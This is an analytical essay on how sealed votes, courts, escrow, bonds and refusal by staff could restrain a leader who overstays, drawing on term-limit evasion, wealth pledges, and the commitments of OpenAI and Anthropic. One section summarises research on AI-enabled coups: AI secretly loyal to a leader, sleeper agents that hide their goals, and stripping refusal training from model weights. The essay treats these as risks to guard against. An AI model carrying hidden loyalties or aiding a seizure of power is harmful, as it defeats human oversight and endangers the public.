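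Signing the letter was probably less risky than most public dissent. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and that both companies expressed support. Meta declined to comment. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi thought this careful wording allowed so many people to sign.

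Almost a quarter of signatories nevertheless withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or valued their privacy. A missing name is also not always the signer's choice. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, who signed with a real name but said the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

If none of the 267 would have signed by name, the anonymous option increased the number of signatures by 31 per cent. If all of them would have, it added no signatures and left 267 names off the letter. The list does not show which is closer to the truth, because the organisers did not give some employees a version without the option for comparison.

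The list also doesn't show how many employees disagreed, since nobody could sign against the letter. According to figures reproduced by thezvi and based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The rest may have objected, feared exposure or never seen the letter. A sealed vote asking every employee for a yes or a no would avoid this uncertainty if nobody abstained.

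People who signed the letter also held very different opinions. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". A total of 90 votes for a limit could hide similar disagreements about when it applies, and the leader could exploit them.

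The organisers published the names and the count at once, so the letter did not test a seal. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that journalists had learned employees were circulating the letter even before it was published. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. Employees learned how many others agreed with them on the day the letter was published, whereas the institute's colleagues would have to wait ten years to find out.

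## How an opened vote could restrain someone who already has power

When the institute's votes open in year ten, everyone learns that 90 of the 100 founders wanted leaders to step down after eight years. The leader can still refuse to leave, so the result restrains them only if it prompts other people to act, or if the founders have already arranged for something to happen when the votes open.

### Resisting together

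Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Rulers respect limits when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens will act together against a breach. But a breach rarely hurts everyone equally, and those who gain from it have little reason to defend those who lose.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turns Weingast's model into a game for a leader and two other players, here called Maya and Tom. The leader can leave them both alone, take from both, or take from only one. The leader takes 6 units from each victim but gains only 3, because the other half is wasted. A leader who takes only from Maya gives Tom 1 of those 3 units to buy his support. The attempt fails only if both Maya and Tom resist. Suppose each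 player who resists loses 1 unit, whether or not the attempt fails. The table compares each outcome with being left alone.

| What they do | The leader takes from both | The leader takes from Maya and pays Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | Maya −1, Tom −1 | Maya −1, Tom −1 |
| Only Maya resists | Maya −7, Tom −6 | Maya −7, Tom +1 |
| Only Tom resists | Maya −6, Tom −7 | Maya −6, Tom 0 |
| Neither resists | Maya −6, Tom −6 | Maya −6, Tom +1 |

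If the leader takes from both, each of them wants to resist as long as the other will. Suppose Maya thinks Tom will resist with probability p. She does better by resisting if

−p − 7(1 − p) > −6, that is, if p > 1/6.

If she loses c units instead of 1 by resisting, she needs p, the chance that Tom will join her, to be above c/6. A 17 per cent chance is enough if she loses 1 unit, but she needs to be 83 per cent sure if she loses 5, perhaps because she would probably lose her job.

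An opened vote can raise p. Before it opens, Maya may not know whether Tom objects to the leader staying for a ninth year. Afterwards, she knows that 90 of the founders backed the limit and that Tom knows it too.

The vote can also settle what counts as a breach. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that law can work without a central enforcer if ordinary people punish breaches themselves, for example by refusing to cooperate with the offender. To act together, they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. Otherwise Maya may protest about the budget and Tom about the ninth year, and neither will get much support. The paper's model predicts that the standard must be clear, stable, open and general. "Eight years and no more" is clear, but sealing the result makes the standard less open. Publishing the wording on the founding day and sealing only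 the votes would help.

Still, the vote is weaker evidence about p than it looks, because it recorded which rule the 90 founders wanted, not what they would risk to enforce it. If Tom is as likely as any other founder to have voted yes, and only a fifth of the yes voters would now take a risk to enforce the limit, p is 18 per cent. That is just high enough if a founder loses 1 unit by resisting, and far too low if the loss is 5.

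The bribe in the last column is harder to overcome. Tom does better by not resisting, whatever Maya does, so Maya doesn't resist either. Tom may have voted yes sincerely ten years ago, when he didn't know that the pay rise would go to him.

Weingast's answer is that the players will meet again. Suppose Maya and Tom each refuse to help anyone who has failed to resist before, and the leader takes from both for ever once either has stood by. Resisting now costs Tom 1 unit and preserves his safety, while standing by earns him 1 unit now and costs him 6 in every later round. If he values each round at δ times the one before, he resists when

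6δ / (1 − δ) > 2, that is, when δ > 1/4.

Cason and Mui give the same cut-off. Even quite short-sighted people could therefore restrain a leader, as long as they expect one another to follow this strategy.

But repetition also lets the leader punish Tom for helping Maya, by making him the next victim. Cason and Mui tested this in repeated games with 378 participants at two universities. Among the eight-round games in which the leader took from other players in at least six rounds, there were nine in which only the bribed player had resisted in the first round. The leader then targeted that player in eight of the nine. In another 13 games, both players had resisted in the first round, and the leader targeted the bribed player in 10. With repetition alone, leaders still tried to divide the other two at least half the time.

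Two changes made resistance more common. In one version, the researchers reshuffled the players' labels every round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted before. Bribed players then resisted significantly more often. In another, the two players could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, though they did not have to keep their word. Leaders then tried to divide them substantially less often. The bribed player's message mattered most, and players coordinated resistance better through these messages than through the record of past rounds. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer.

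These results add to the case for opening only the total, but they also suggest that the total may not be enough. The messages worked when they were recent, private and sent by the person whose help mattered, whereas the institute's votes are ten years old and the leader can read the result. When the votes are opened, the colleagues might do better to hold a second, private count of who is prepared to act now.

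Tom also has a reason to distrust the bribe. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) examines why supporters doubt a ruler's promises when nothing constrains the ruler, who may ignore them once established. Tom has this year's pay rise, but nothing guarantees next year's. An opened vote could persuade him that he would be safer siding with his colleagues than with the leader, because enough of them want the limit.

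### Courts and automatic legal effect

The founders could write into the institute's charter that a majority yes vote removes anyone who has led for more than eight years. Once the votes are opened, any colleague could ask a court to enforce the charter. This would work only if the court accepted the sealed vote as valid and someone the leader does not control carried out the ruling. An institute in a country with independent courts could probably rely on this, since its bank would obey a court order. It would be less reliable against a national ruler, who may have appointed the judges and may command the police.

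A ruler can also keep the law but interpret it narrowly. Patell and Guest describe how the American executive has done this with limits on war. Presidents who use force without prior approval from Congress must report it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. But the executive argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and that its 2018 strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons that was over in an afternoon could fall outside both conditions.

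In one of the main objections to *Enforcing Far-Future Contracts for Governments*, a commenter argued that judges who disliked a delayed land tax could always find a constitutional reason to reject it, such as calling it a seizure of property without compensation. The author replied that this argument would defeat almost any policy. That reply is reasonable for a land tax but weaker for a limit on power, because the person being restrained may choose the judges.

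An automatic rule relies less on courts because it changes who has to act. Patell and Guest give the example of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a significant breach to the United Nations Security Council, UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Countries that wanted to protect Iran would have to get that resolution passed, because blocking it would bring the sanctions back.

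The institute could tell its bank to stop accepting the leader's signature after eight years unless 67 colleagues had voted in secret to renew the leader's authority to sign. The leader would then need 67 votes to keep that authority, and colleagues would not have to organise a removal to end it. But the leader might move the money to another bank in year seven, so any change of bank should also need an outsider's signature.

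Patell and Guest point out that it is hard to decide whether automatic penalties should include an override. A powerful party might use an override to escape the penalty, but without one, a false alarm could be disastrous.

Any law needs somebody who wants to defend it. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) argues that rulers can commit themselves to respecting people's rights only if they share more power than they would later like to. Sharing power gives more people an income from the existing arrangement and therefore a reason to protect it. At the institute, five department heads whose budgets are guaranteed by the charter would have more reason to defend it than 99 employees who gain little from it.

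### Making it expensive to stay

A larger deposit would not solve the problem with the 10-unit bond. Even if the institute held back all 20 units that a leader gets under the limit, a leader who forfeited them and stayed would still have 80 of the 100 units from staying. Founders cannot easily deposit more at the founding, because most of what is at stake doesn't exist yet. Forethought notes the same difficulty with deals about future wealth, since people can't put wealth into escrow before they own it.

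A reward for leaving is more affordable. A pension of 81 units would make stepping down worth 101, slightly more than staying. If the other 99 split the cost, each would pay about 0.8 units, compared with the 5 units each gains from the limit. An outside trustee would have to hold the money and pay it only after the leader had left, because otherwise the leader could take the pension and stay.

Patell and Guest consider escrow on a much larger scale, as a way for the United States to back its promise of restraint. They identify three problems:

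- **Returning the deposit:** If the country gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. It could instead house AI chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.
- **Setting the amount:** Because of the "power shift", a sum fixed today may be too small later. The deposit could instead grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.
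- **Preventing theft:** A country strong enough to overrun its rivals might also take back its deposit by force. If the holder could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, the aggressor would have to strike the holder and its rival at the same time.

The perpetual bonds in *Enforcing Far-Future Contracts for Governments*, which stop paying only if a delayed law takes effect on time, put a debt in place of a deposit. The government would sell $1 trillion of them, with payments that rise with inflation, and the law's deadline would be year 50. The proposal relies on the difference between what a distant cost is worth today and what it will be worth when it arrives. At an annual interest rate of r, $1 due in 50 years is worth

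1 / (1 + r)⁵⁰

today. The table shows what this means for the bonds, with all amounts adjusted for inflation.

| | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of $1 due in 50 years | $0.23 | $0.09 |
| Annual payment on the bonds | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Value today of the first 50 years of payments | $772 billion | $913 billion |
| Value today of all later payments | $228 billion | $87 billion |
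| Value in year 50 of all later payments | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Investors who are sure that the law will take effect pay only for the first 50 years. In year 50, the government can pass the law and save $1 trillion, or break the promise and keep paying. By the same arithmetic, a land tax that starts in 50 years costs today's landowners only 23 or 9 per cent as much as one that starts now. The proposal would use some of the money from the bonds to compensate them for that too.

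In the author's worst case, investors pay only for the first 50 years of payments and the government then breaks its promise, so it has received nothing for the later payments. The author considers this a small loss. It is fairly small at a discount rate of 5 per cent, but at 3 per cent it is nearly a quarter of the bonds' value.

Commenters thought that a future government would cancel the bonds, or that a court would declare them contrary to public policy. The author, who works at an investment firm, answered that this would be a default, and that investors would sell the country's ordinary bonds, which would push up its borrowing costs. A commenter replied that investors could tell an unusual debt from a normal one, especially if a court had cancelled the unusual one. The author accepted that the method of default might matter.

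A small rise in borrowing costs would be enough to offset the saving from cancelling the bonds. At 3 per cent interest, cancelling them would save $30 billion a year. American government debt was about $33 trillion at the time, so an increase of only 0.09 percentage points in its average interest rate would add the same amount to annual interest payments. The increase would take years to have its full effect, though, because the government would pay the higher rate only as it replaced old debt with new.

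Another commenter argued that if investors expected the government to break its promise, the price would already reflect this, so breaking it would do the government no further harm. The author compared this to refusing to pay a lottery winner because the ticket had been worth very little before the draw. The same commenter doubted that politicians care much about public debt, since they don't pay it themselves and can leave it to their successors. The author thought even selfish politicians would pass the law, because it would let them borrow another $1 trillion to spend on winning votes.

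The bonds would also create opponents of the law. Just before the deadline, bondholders would stand to lose up to $1 trillion if the law took effect, and they could spend part of that amount lobbying against it.

The bonds' biggest weakness as a limit on power is that a leader who controls the institute's budget can make the payments with the institute's money and lose nothing personally. The bonds would restrain that leader only if the institute needed new loans and lenders refused to provide them. A sealed vote adds another difficulty, because investors buying the bonds could not know whether the limit had passed.

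### Refusal by the people a ruler needs

A leader who ignores the courts and can afford the penalties still needs people to run the institute. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Suppose 30 colleagues could halt the institute by refusing to work. If each of the 90 yes voters had an independent 40 per cent chance of refusing, the probability that at least 30 would refuse is about 92 per cent. If each had a 30 per cent chance, the probability would be only about 28 per cent. A minority could therefore be enough, but its success would depend heavily on how willing people were to take the risk.

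In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues argued that AI systems far more capable than those of the time could remove this dependence. They identified three risk factors.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, a country under military pressure replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has clearly specified which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could help the head of state seize power. A government could also replace officials with AI systems, which would not resign or leak documents as the officials might.

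The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have obedient AI systems train the next generation to serve him in secret, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Some of these systems might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations.

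The third is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use systems that surpass human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. They could then develop weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm, or take control of the army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening.

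In the game with Maya and Tom, the leader's attempt fails if both resist. But if the leader no longer needs either of them, the attempt may succeed even when both resist. Let s be the chance that joint resistance still works. If resisting subtracts 1 from Maya's payoff, she resists only if p × s is above 1/6.

| Chance that joint resistance works | How sure Maya must be that Tom will resist |
|---|---|
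| 100% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 67% |
| Less than 17% | She never resists |

In the last row, even a vote of 99 to 1 gives her no selfish reason to act. The leader can also stop paying Tom, because he no longer needs Tom's support. Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him take power.

The votes should open while the leader still depends on colleagues who could refuse to cooperate. If the leader automates the essential jobs in year six and the votes open in year ten, the colleagues may learn how many of them agree only after their refusal has stopped mattering. The founders could add an earlier trigger, such as any proposal to replace the accounts or security staff with systems that one person controls.

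Davidson and colleagues would also rather make AI systems refuse to help with coups. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse such requests and follow the law, and that they check their systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to power, but think some, such as government oversight and terms of service built into the technology, would be hard for one person to remove.

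### Which costs would bind a leader

If people can no longer restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate, the founders have to create other restraints while they still can. Patell and Guest distinguish four types of cost that a country might accept to make its promise credible.

| Type | When the promiser pays | Example | Can it deter a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only after breaking the promise | Loss of reputation | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |
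| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens | Part of the cost of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining a foreign military base | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but keeping the promise recovers it | Assets in escrow | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |

A leader who has spent 30 units on outside auditors cannot recover that spending by leaving, so staying is still worth 80 units more than leaving. Patell and Guest argue that such spending doesn't show sincerity, because an aggressive state would spend as well. It gains even more than a restrained state from being left alone until it becomes dominant. In their basic model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain.

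They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of breaking the promise. A country might build only AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. Its rivals would then have to verify that the systems they know about have these limits and that no other powerful systems exist. The second is especially difficult because it could require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. The institute's auditors would have a similar problem. They could check that every known bank account needed two signatures, but they would also have to show that the leader had no other accounts.

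Even verified limits might not last. Someone with access to a system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can often cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor, or make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon without further help from AI. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of systems to pass its limits on to the next, but warn that this could make dangerous mistakes impossible to correct.

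An "active shield" is a proposed weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. To trust it, rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction and that its owner had few ordinary weapons. The shield would also have to detect a real attack, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. A weapon that switches itself off outside a set area is easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location.

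Another device would damage its owner's assets after a breach. For example, it could cut the power to a country's important military data centres if sensors detected that the country had struck first. An enemy could try to trigger the device with false evidence. The heavier the penalty, the more certain the owner would want to be that such an attempt would fail.

Patell and Guest also propose steps that need no major technical breakthrough. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and require the president to consult Congress before using force. They expect each measure to be inadequate alone but think several together might be enough to reassure an uncertain rival. Even with major technical advances, it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain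 the United States would become dominant and wanted to destroy it.

### Who would carry out the agreement

Forethought looks for ways to enforce a deal between two great powers when nobody stands above them. One is for both to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. Suppose a breach brings a one-off gain of g but ends cooperation worth b a year, and each side values next year at δ times this year. Keeping the deal is better if

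g < bδ / (1 − δ).

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, cooperation can withstand any one-off gain from cheating that is less than nine times cooperation's annual value. But this holds only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single breach is decisive. A country that could secretly build enough strength to dominate its rival would have no retaliation to fear. Earlier arms control agreements addressed both problems. They used satellites and inspections to check compliance, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable.

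Forethought also suggests that each side could give AI systems the authority to retaliate, even if its human leaders no longer saw any point in it. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach, unlike the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching a nuclear counterattack. Each side could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal, but a rival would have to confirm that such a system worked as described.

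The two sides could instead build a neutral, AI-run force strong enough to punish either of them. The well-known flaw in human versions of this idea is that any force strong enough to do the job is worth capturing. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but nobody has shown that it can be. The two sides could also gradually merge functions until neither can manage without the other, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. For AI, Forethought cites a proposal that the major powers develop the most advanced systems together.

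At the institute, the neutral force could be an outside trustee who must sign every large payment from the founding day. The founders would instruct the trustee to stop signing if the opened votes showed a yes majority and the leader had served more than eight years. Changing those instructions would also require the trustee's signature, so the leader could not cancel them alone. The leader could still bribe or threaten the trustee, and a trustee who can stop every large payment could come to dominate the institute. To reduce both risks, the institute could have three trustees in different countries, any two of whom could approve a payment. They would be harder to bribe or threaten, and no single trustee could control the institute by blocking payments.

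## What happened to earlier limits and promises

No group is known to have opened sealed votes to restrain a leader. But countries have set term limits before knowing which president would want to break them, entrepreneurs have promised money they had not yet made, and AI companies have promised restraint before it required them to give up much. Most of these commitments were public from the start, so they are poor evidence about sealing, but they are better evidence about whether a limit that people accept early still holds once somebody would gain by breaking it.

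### Presidential term limits

Countries readily accepted term limits. The National Democratic Institute's *Holding the Line* reports that 43 of the 45 African countries with executive presidents adopted them during the move to democracy that began in the 1990s. Even leaders who later overstayed have endorsed the principle. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on leaders "who want to overstay in power" (Grothe and Vaughan, *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a 2026 study for the research organisation Freedom House). Uganda's parliament repealed its two-term limit in 2005 and its age limit for presidents in 2017, and Museveni is still in office.

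*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) has the most useful count of such cases. It covers every occasion from 2000 to August 2018 on which a president reached the end of the last term the constitution allowed, except in some very small countries and a few with unusual arrangements. It counts 234 cases in 106 countries. A president who reached the limit twice appears twice, like Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, who extended his time in office in 2006 and failed to do so again in 2010.

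Versteeg and colleagues recorded 60 attempts to evade the limit, of which 40 succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Ruling through a chosen successor | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

There were 60 attempts to evade the limit at 234 deadlines, a rate of 26 per cent, although Versteeg and colleagues put the share at about one-third overall and about half outside the strongest democracies. Over the whole sample, the limit held at 194 deadlines, or 83 per cent, because either nobody tried to evade it or the attempt failed.

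The institute's founders worried that a leader would hand the title to a loyal deputy, as Vladimir Putin did in 2008, when Dmitry Medvedev became Russia's president and Putin became prime minister. The record is mildly encouraging, since four of the six leaders who tried this failed, but six cases are too few to rely on. A deputy who holds the office has less reason to keep taking orders.

No president in the sample simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this partly to the clarity of term limits, since anyone can count the years. China's government routinely violates the constitutional right to free speech without amending it, but in 2018 it amended the constitution to remove the presidential term limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 legislators in favour. This supports choosing a narrow rule such as "eight years and no more" over a broad promise to share control. It also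 suggests that the institute's leader would try to change the rule before breaking it, so the founders need to protect the amendment procedure as carefully as the limit.

### Why some attempts failed

Fifteen of the 40 attempts to amend a constitution failed, 12 of them because the president met unexpected resistance. Four of those 12 presidents backed down quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often using harassment and intimidation.

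Paraguay's 1992 constitution limited presidents to a single five-year term. President Horacio Cartes had solid majorities in both chambers, and two opposition parties supported an amendment to allow re-election because their own former presidents also wanted to run again. The Senate approved it. Another party then called its supporters to protest, nearly 3,000 people did so in the capital, and some of them burned the part of the Congress building where the Senate met. One protester died. Journalists' associations and the Catholic Church also opposed the amendment, and Cartes announced in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción that he would not run.

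Versteeg and colleagues offer two explanations for such surprises. Presidents misjudge their popularity because people hide their opinions, as Kuran argued. An amendment also gives scattered opponents something to rally against at a known time, which the coordination model of resistance requires.

Opening the sealed votes could give opponents a similar rallying point, but it would also show a leader who had underestimated the opposition how large it is. If Cartes had known how many people opposed a second term, he might have chosen a quieter method than a public amendment. The institute's leader will learn the total at the same time as everyone else, and may have prepared for it.

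Courts did much less than protesters to stop these attempts. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked Uribe in 2010, was the only national court to halt one, though Niger's also tried. Courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful evasions by approving them. The one president who failed after turning to the courts failed because a regional court became involved. This gives the institute some reason to prefer judges from outside the country. National courts can still matter when others support them. In Senegal, after the period that Versteeg and colleagues studied, the Constitutional Council stopped President Macky Sall from delaying the election of February 2024. Grothe and Vaughan report that civil society had also strongly opposed the delay, and Senegal voted that March.

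Stricter rules for amendments did not stop a ruler with enough support. Rwanda required three-quarters of each chamber of parliament, and then a majority in a referendum, to approve a change to its presidential term limit. President Paul Kagame's supporters collected 3.6 million signatures in a country with about six million voters, and the change passed both stages overwhelmingly. Kagame was popular after years of recovery and stability, but his party also had a representative watching over every ten households, so nobody can tell how many people signed freely.

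A high threshold for changing the rules can even protect the ruler. Togo needs four-fifths of its legislature to amend the constitution, or two-thirds followed by a referendum, and this requirement blocked efforts to restore the term limits it had lost. In 2024 Togo adopted a new constitution with a parliamentary system, and President Faure Gnassingbé moved to a powerful new post with no term limit. If the institute's founders required 90 votes to change their rules, a leader who got the limit removed would need only ten allies to block its return.

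*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) suggests making term limits easier to accept by letting presidents return later. It argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are then more likely to step down, and that their absence gives rivals time to grow stronger. The institute could let a director return after four years away. That would give the director less reason to stay on, but it would work only if the interim director were not a placeholder.

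### More recent counts

Grothe and Vaughan report that by July 2026, the current heads of state in at least 36 countries had changed the rules on their tenure or benefited from such changes. In 2025 alone, the presidents of Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau made it possible for themselves to stay in office longer. More than 85 per cent of the presidents trying to extend their time in office governed countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free".

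The figure of 36 leaves out leaders who stepped down on time, so it is not a success rate. A president who overstays by 30 years also remains in such a count for all 30.

There is some evidence that evasion of term limits has become more common in Africa. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) lists 14 countries whose leaders had evaded limits to stay beyond two terms, and reports that an earlier trend towards obeying the limits has reversed since 2015. The 83 per cent from the earlier study may therefore be too optimistic a guide to the present.

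### Pledges to give away future wealth

Wealth pledges resemble a limit on power because signers agree to give up part of a fortune that may grow enormously. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*. Wikipedia's *The Giving Pledge* notes that the promise is public but not a legal contract.

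By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples or families had signed the Giving Pledge. According to a count by the same institute, a progressive think tank, John and Laura Arnold were the only living signers among the original 57 Americans to have given away half their wealth. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old* reports that the Arnolds had donated about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, which means they had given away about 62 per cent of the total.

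This count makes the pledge look worse than it is, because living signers still have time to keep their promise. Signers who have died are a fairer test. The Wealth Advisor reports that eight of those 22 (36 per cent) had given away at least half their wealth.

Deciding what counts as a gift is also difficult. Fortune (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the signers' donations went to private foundations and donor-advised funds, which can hold money for years before passing it to working charities. A spokesperson for the Giving Pledge called the institute's analysis misleading for excluding gifts to foundations. But the Arnolds gave mostly to their own foundation and still passed the test, so the dispute may concern some of the institute's calculations more than others. Whether such gifts count matters for a limit on power, because donors who control a foundation keep the influence that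 comes with the money they gave it.

The growth of the signers' fortunes has made the promise more expensive to keep. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283 per cent richer, so a typical $1 billion had grown to $3.83 billion. Half of that is $1.9 billion, nearly twice the signer's whole fortune at the time of the promise. After giving that away, they would still have much more than they started with, but the amount they have to give has probably grown faster than they expected. This is a financial example of what Patell and Guest call a "power shift".

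Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit earlier, usually before they have sold their companies, by signing a legally binding agreement to give away part of the proceeds. At that stage many founders do not know whether their shares will ever be worth anything. The organisation's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* reports more than $11.5 billion pledged and over $1.5 billion donated, about 13 per cent of the amount pledged. A later page, *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*, reports more than $2 billion donated by over 2,200 members.

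The 13 per cent is not a fulfilment rate either, because most of the pledged money falls due only when a founder sells their company, and a founder whose company fails owes nothing. A fulfilment rate would be the share of members who paid what they owed, among those who had sold a company, and it cannot be calculated from these totals.

### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

OpenAI made two commitments about future power in its 2018 charter, when it was still a small research organisation. It promised to avoid uses of advanced AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a project qualified.

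OpenAI's profit cap was more precise. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, and limited the earliest investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit above the cap would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap cost investors little at the time, because few could count on a hundredfold return.

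When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it removed the cap on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The nonprofit now shares in profits of any size, but it gave up its claim to everything above the caps. That claim would have been worth the most if OpenAI had become extraordinarily rich, which is also when a limit on its power would have mattered most.

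The restructuring ended OpenAI's profit cap, but SFist reports that the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after months of tense talks with California's attorney general. An official with authority over charities was therefore able to win a concession.

### The founders' emails

In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk in an email about a possible dictatorship. They had not planned to disclose the email, but Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company and its leaders in 2024 and published it in his court filings late that year, about seven years after they wrote it.

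The email mainly warned about a man who never gained control of OpenAI. It also questioned why Sam Altman, who did become the dominant figure there, was so keen to be chief executive. Readers in 2024 could learn from it that two founders had worried about both men, but they could not find a rule to hold either man to. A vote on a limit for "whoever comes to dominate" would have been more useful, because it would not have depended on the founders guessing who that would be.

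The disclosure gave both sides evidence. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had "stolen a charity" by adding a profit-making arm. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk himself had wanted such an arm and had tried to control it (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). The 2026 trial also revealed hundreds of pages of other private messages and Brockman's diaries. The company's lawyers denied that any binding agreement to remain a nonprofit had ever existed (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

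On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The deadlines were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. The verdict form required jurors to skip the other questions if they found the deadline had passed, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

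Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal note that follows the case to August, reports that the dispute was still open. Musk had asked for an early final judgment so that he could appeal, but the court had not ruled and he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. Competition law claims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. So far, the emails have embarrassed several people and informed the public, but they have not changed who runs OpenAI.

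Under the ruling, a sealed vote may open too late for anyone to sue. Suppose the institute's leader took charge on the founding day and should have left at the end of year eight. If the votes open at the end of year ten, a two-year deadline for suing has just passed, and a three-year deadline leaves one year. Colleagues could argue that they did not know about the limit until the votes opened, but the leader would reply that they could see who was in charge. The founders should write into the charter that any deadline for suing starts when the votes open.

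This case is a weak test of delayed disclosure in other respects, because the emails were not votes, the people who wrote them were not anonymous, and the public saw them only because a very rich man with his own AI company went to court.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. The company promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Its models were far less powerful then than they are now, so keeping the promise required little sacrifice at first.

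Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy now relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead.

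The argument may be right, but any company that found a promise burdensome would probably make it too, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is sound or merely convenient. They also had no way to hold Anthropic to the original text, because the company could rewrite its own policy.

Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a pledge that applied only if they made the same promise would have dealt with this objection from the start. The conditional pledge for AI researchers works this way, but it binds nobody until enough people sign. A conditional pledge from Anthropic might therefore never have taken effect.

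### The Windfall Clause

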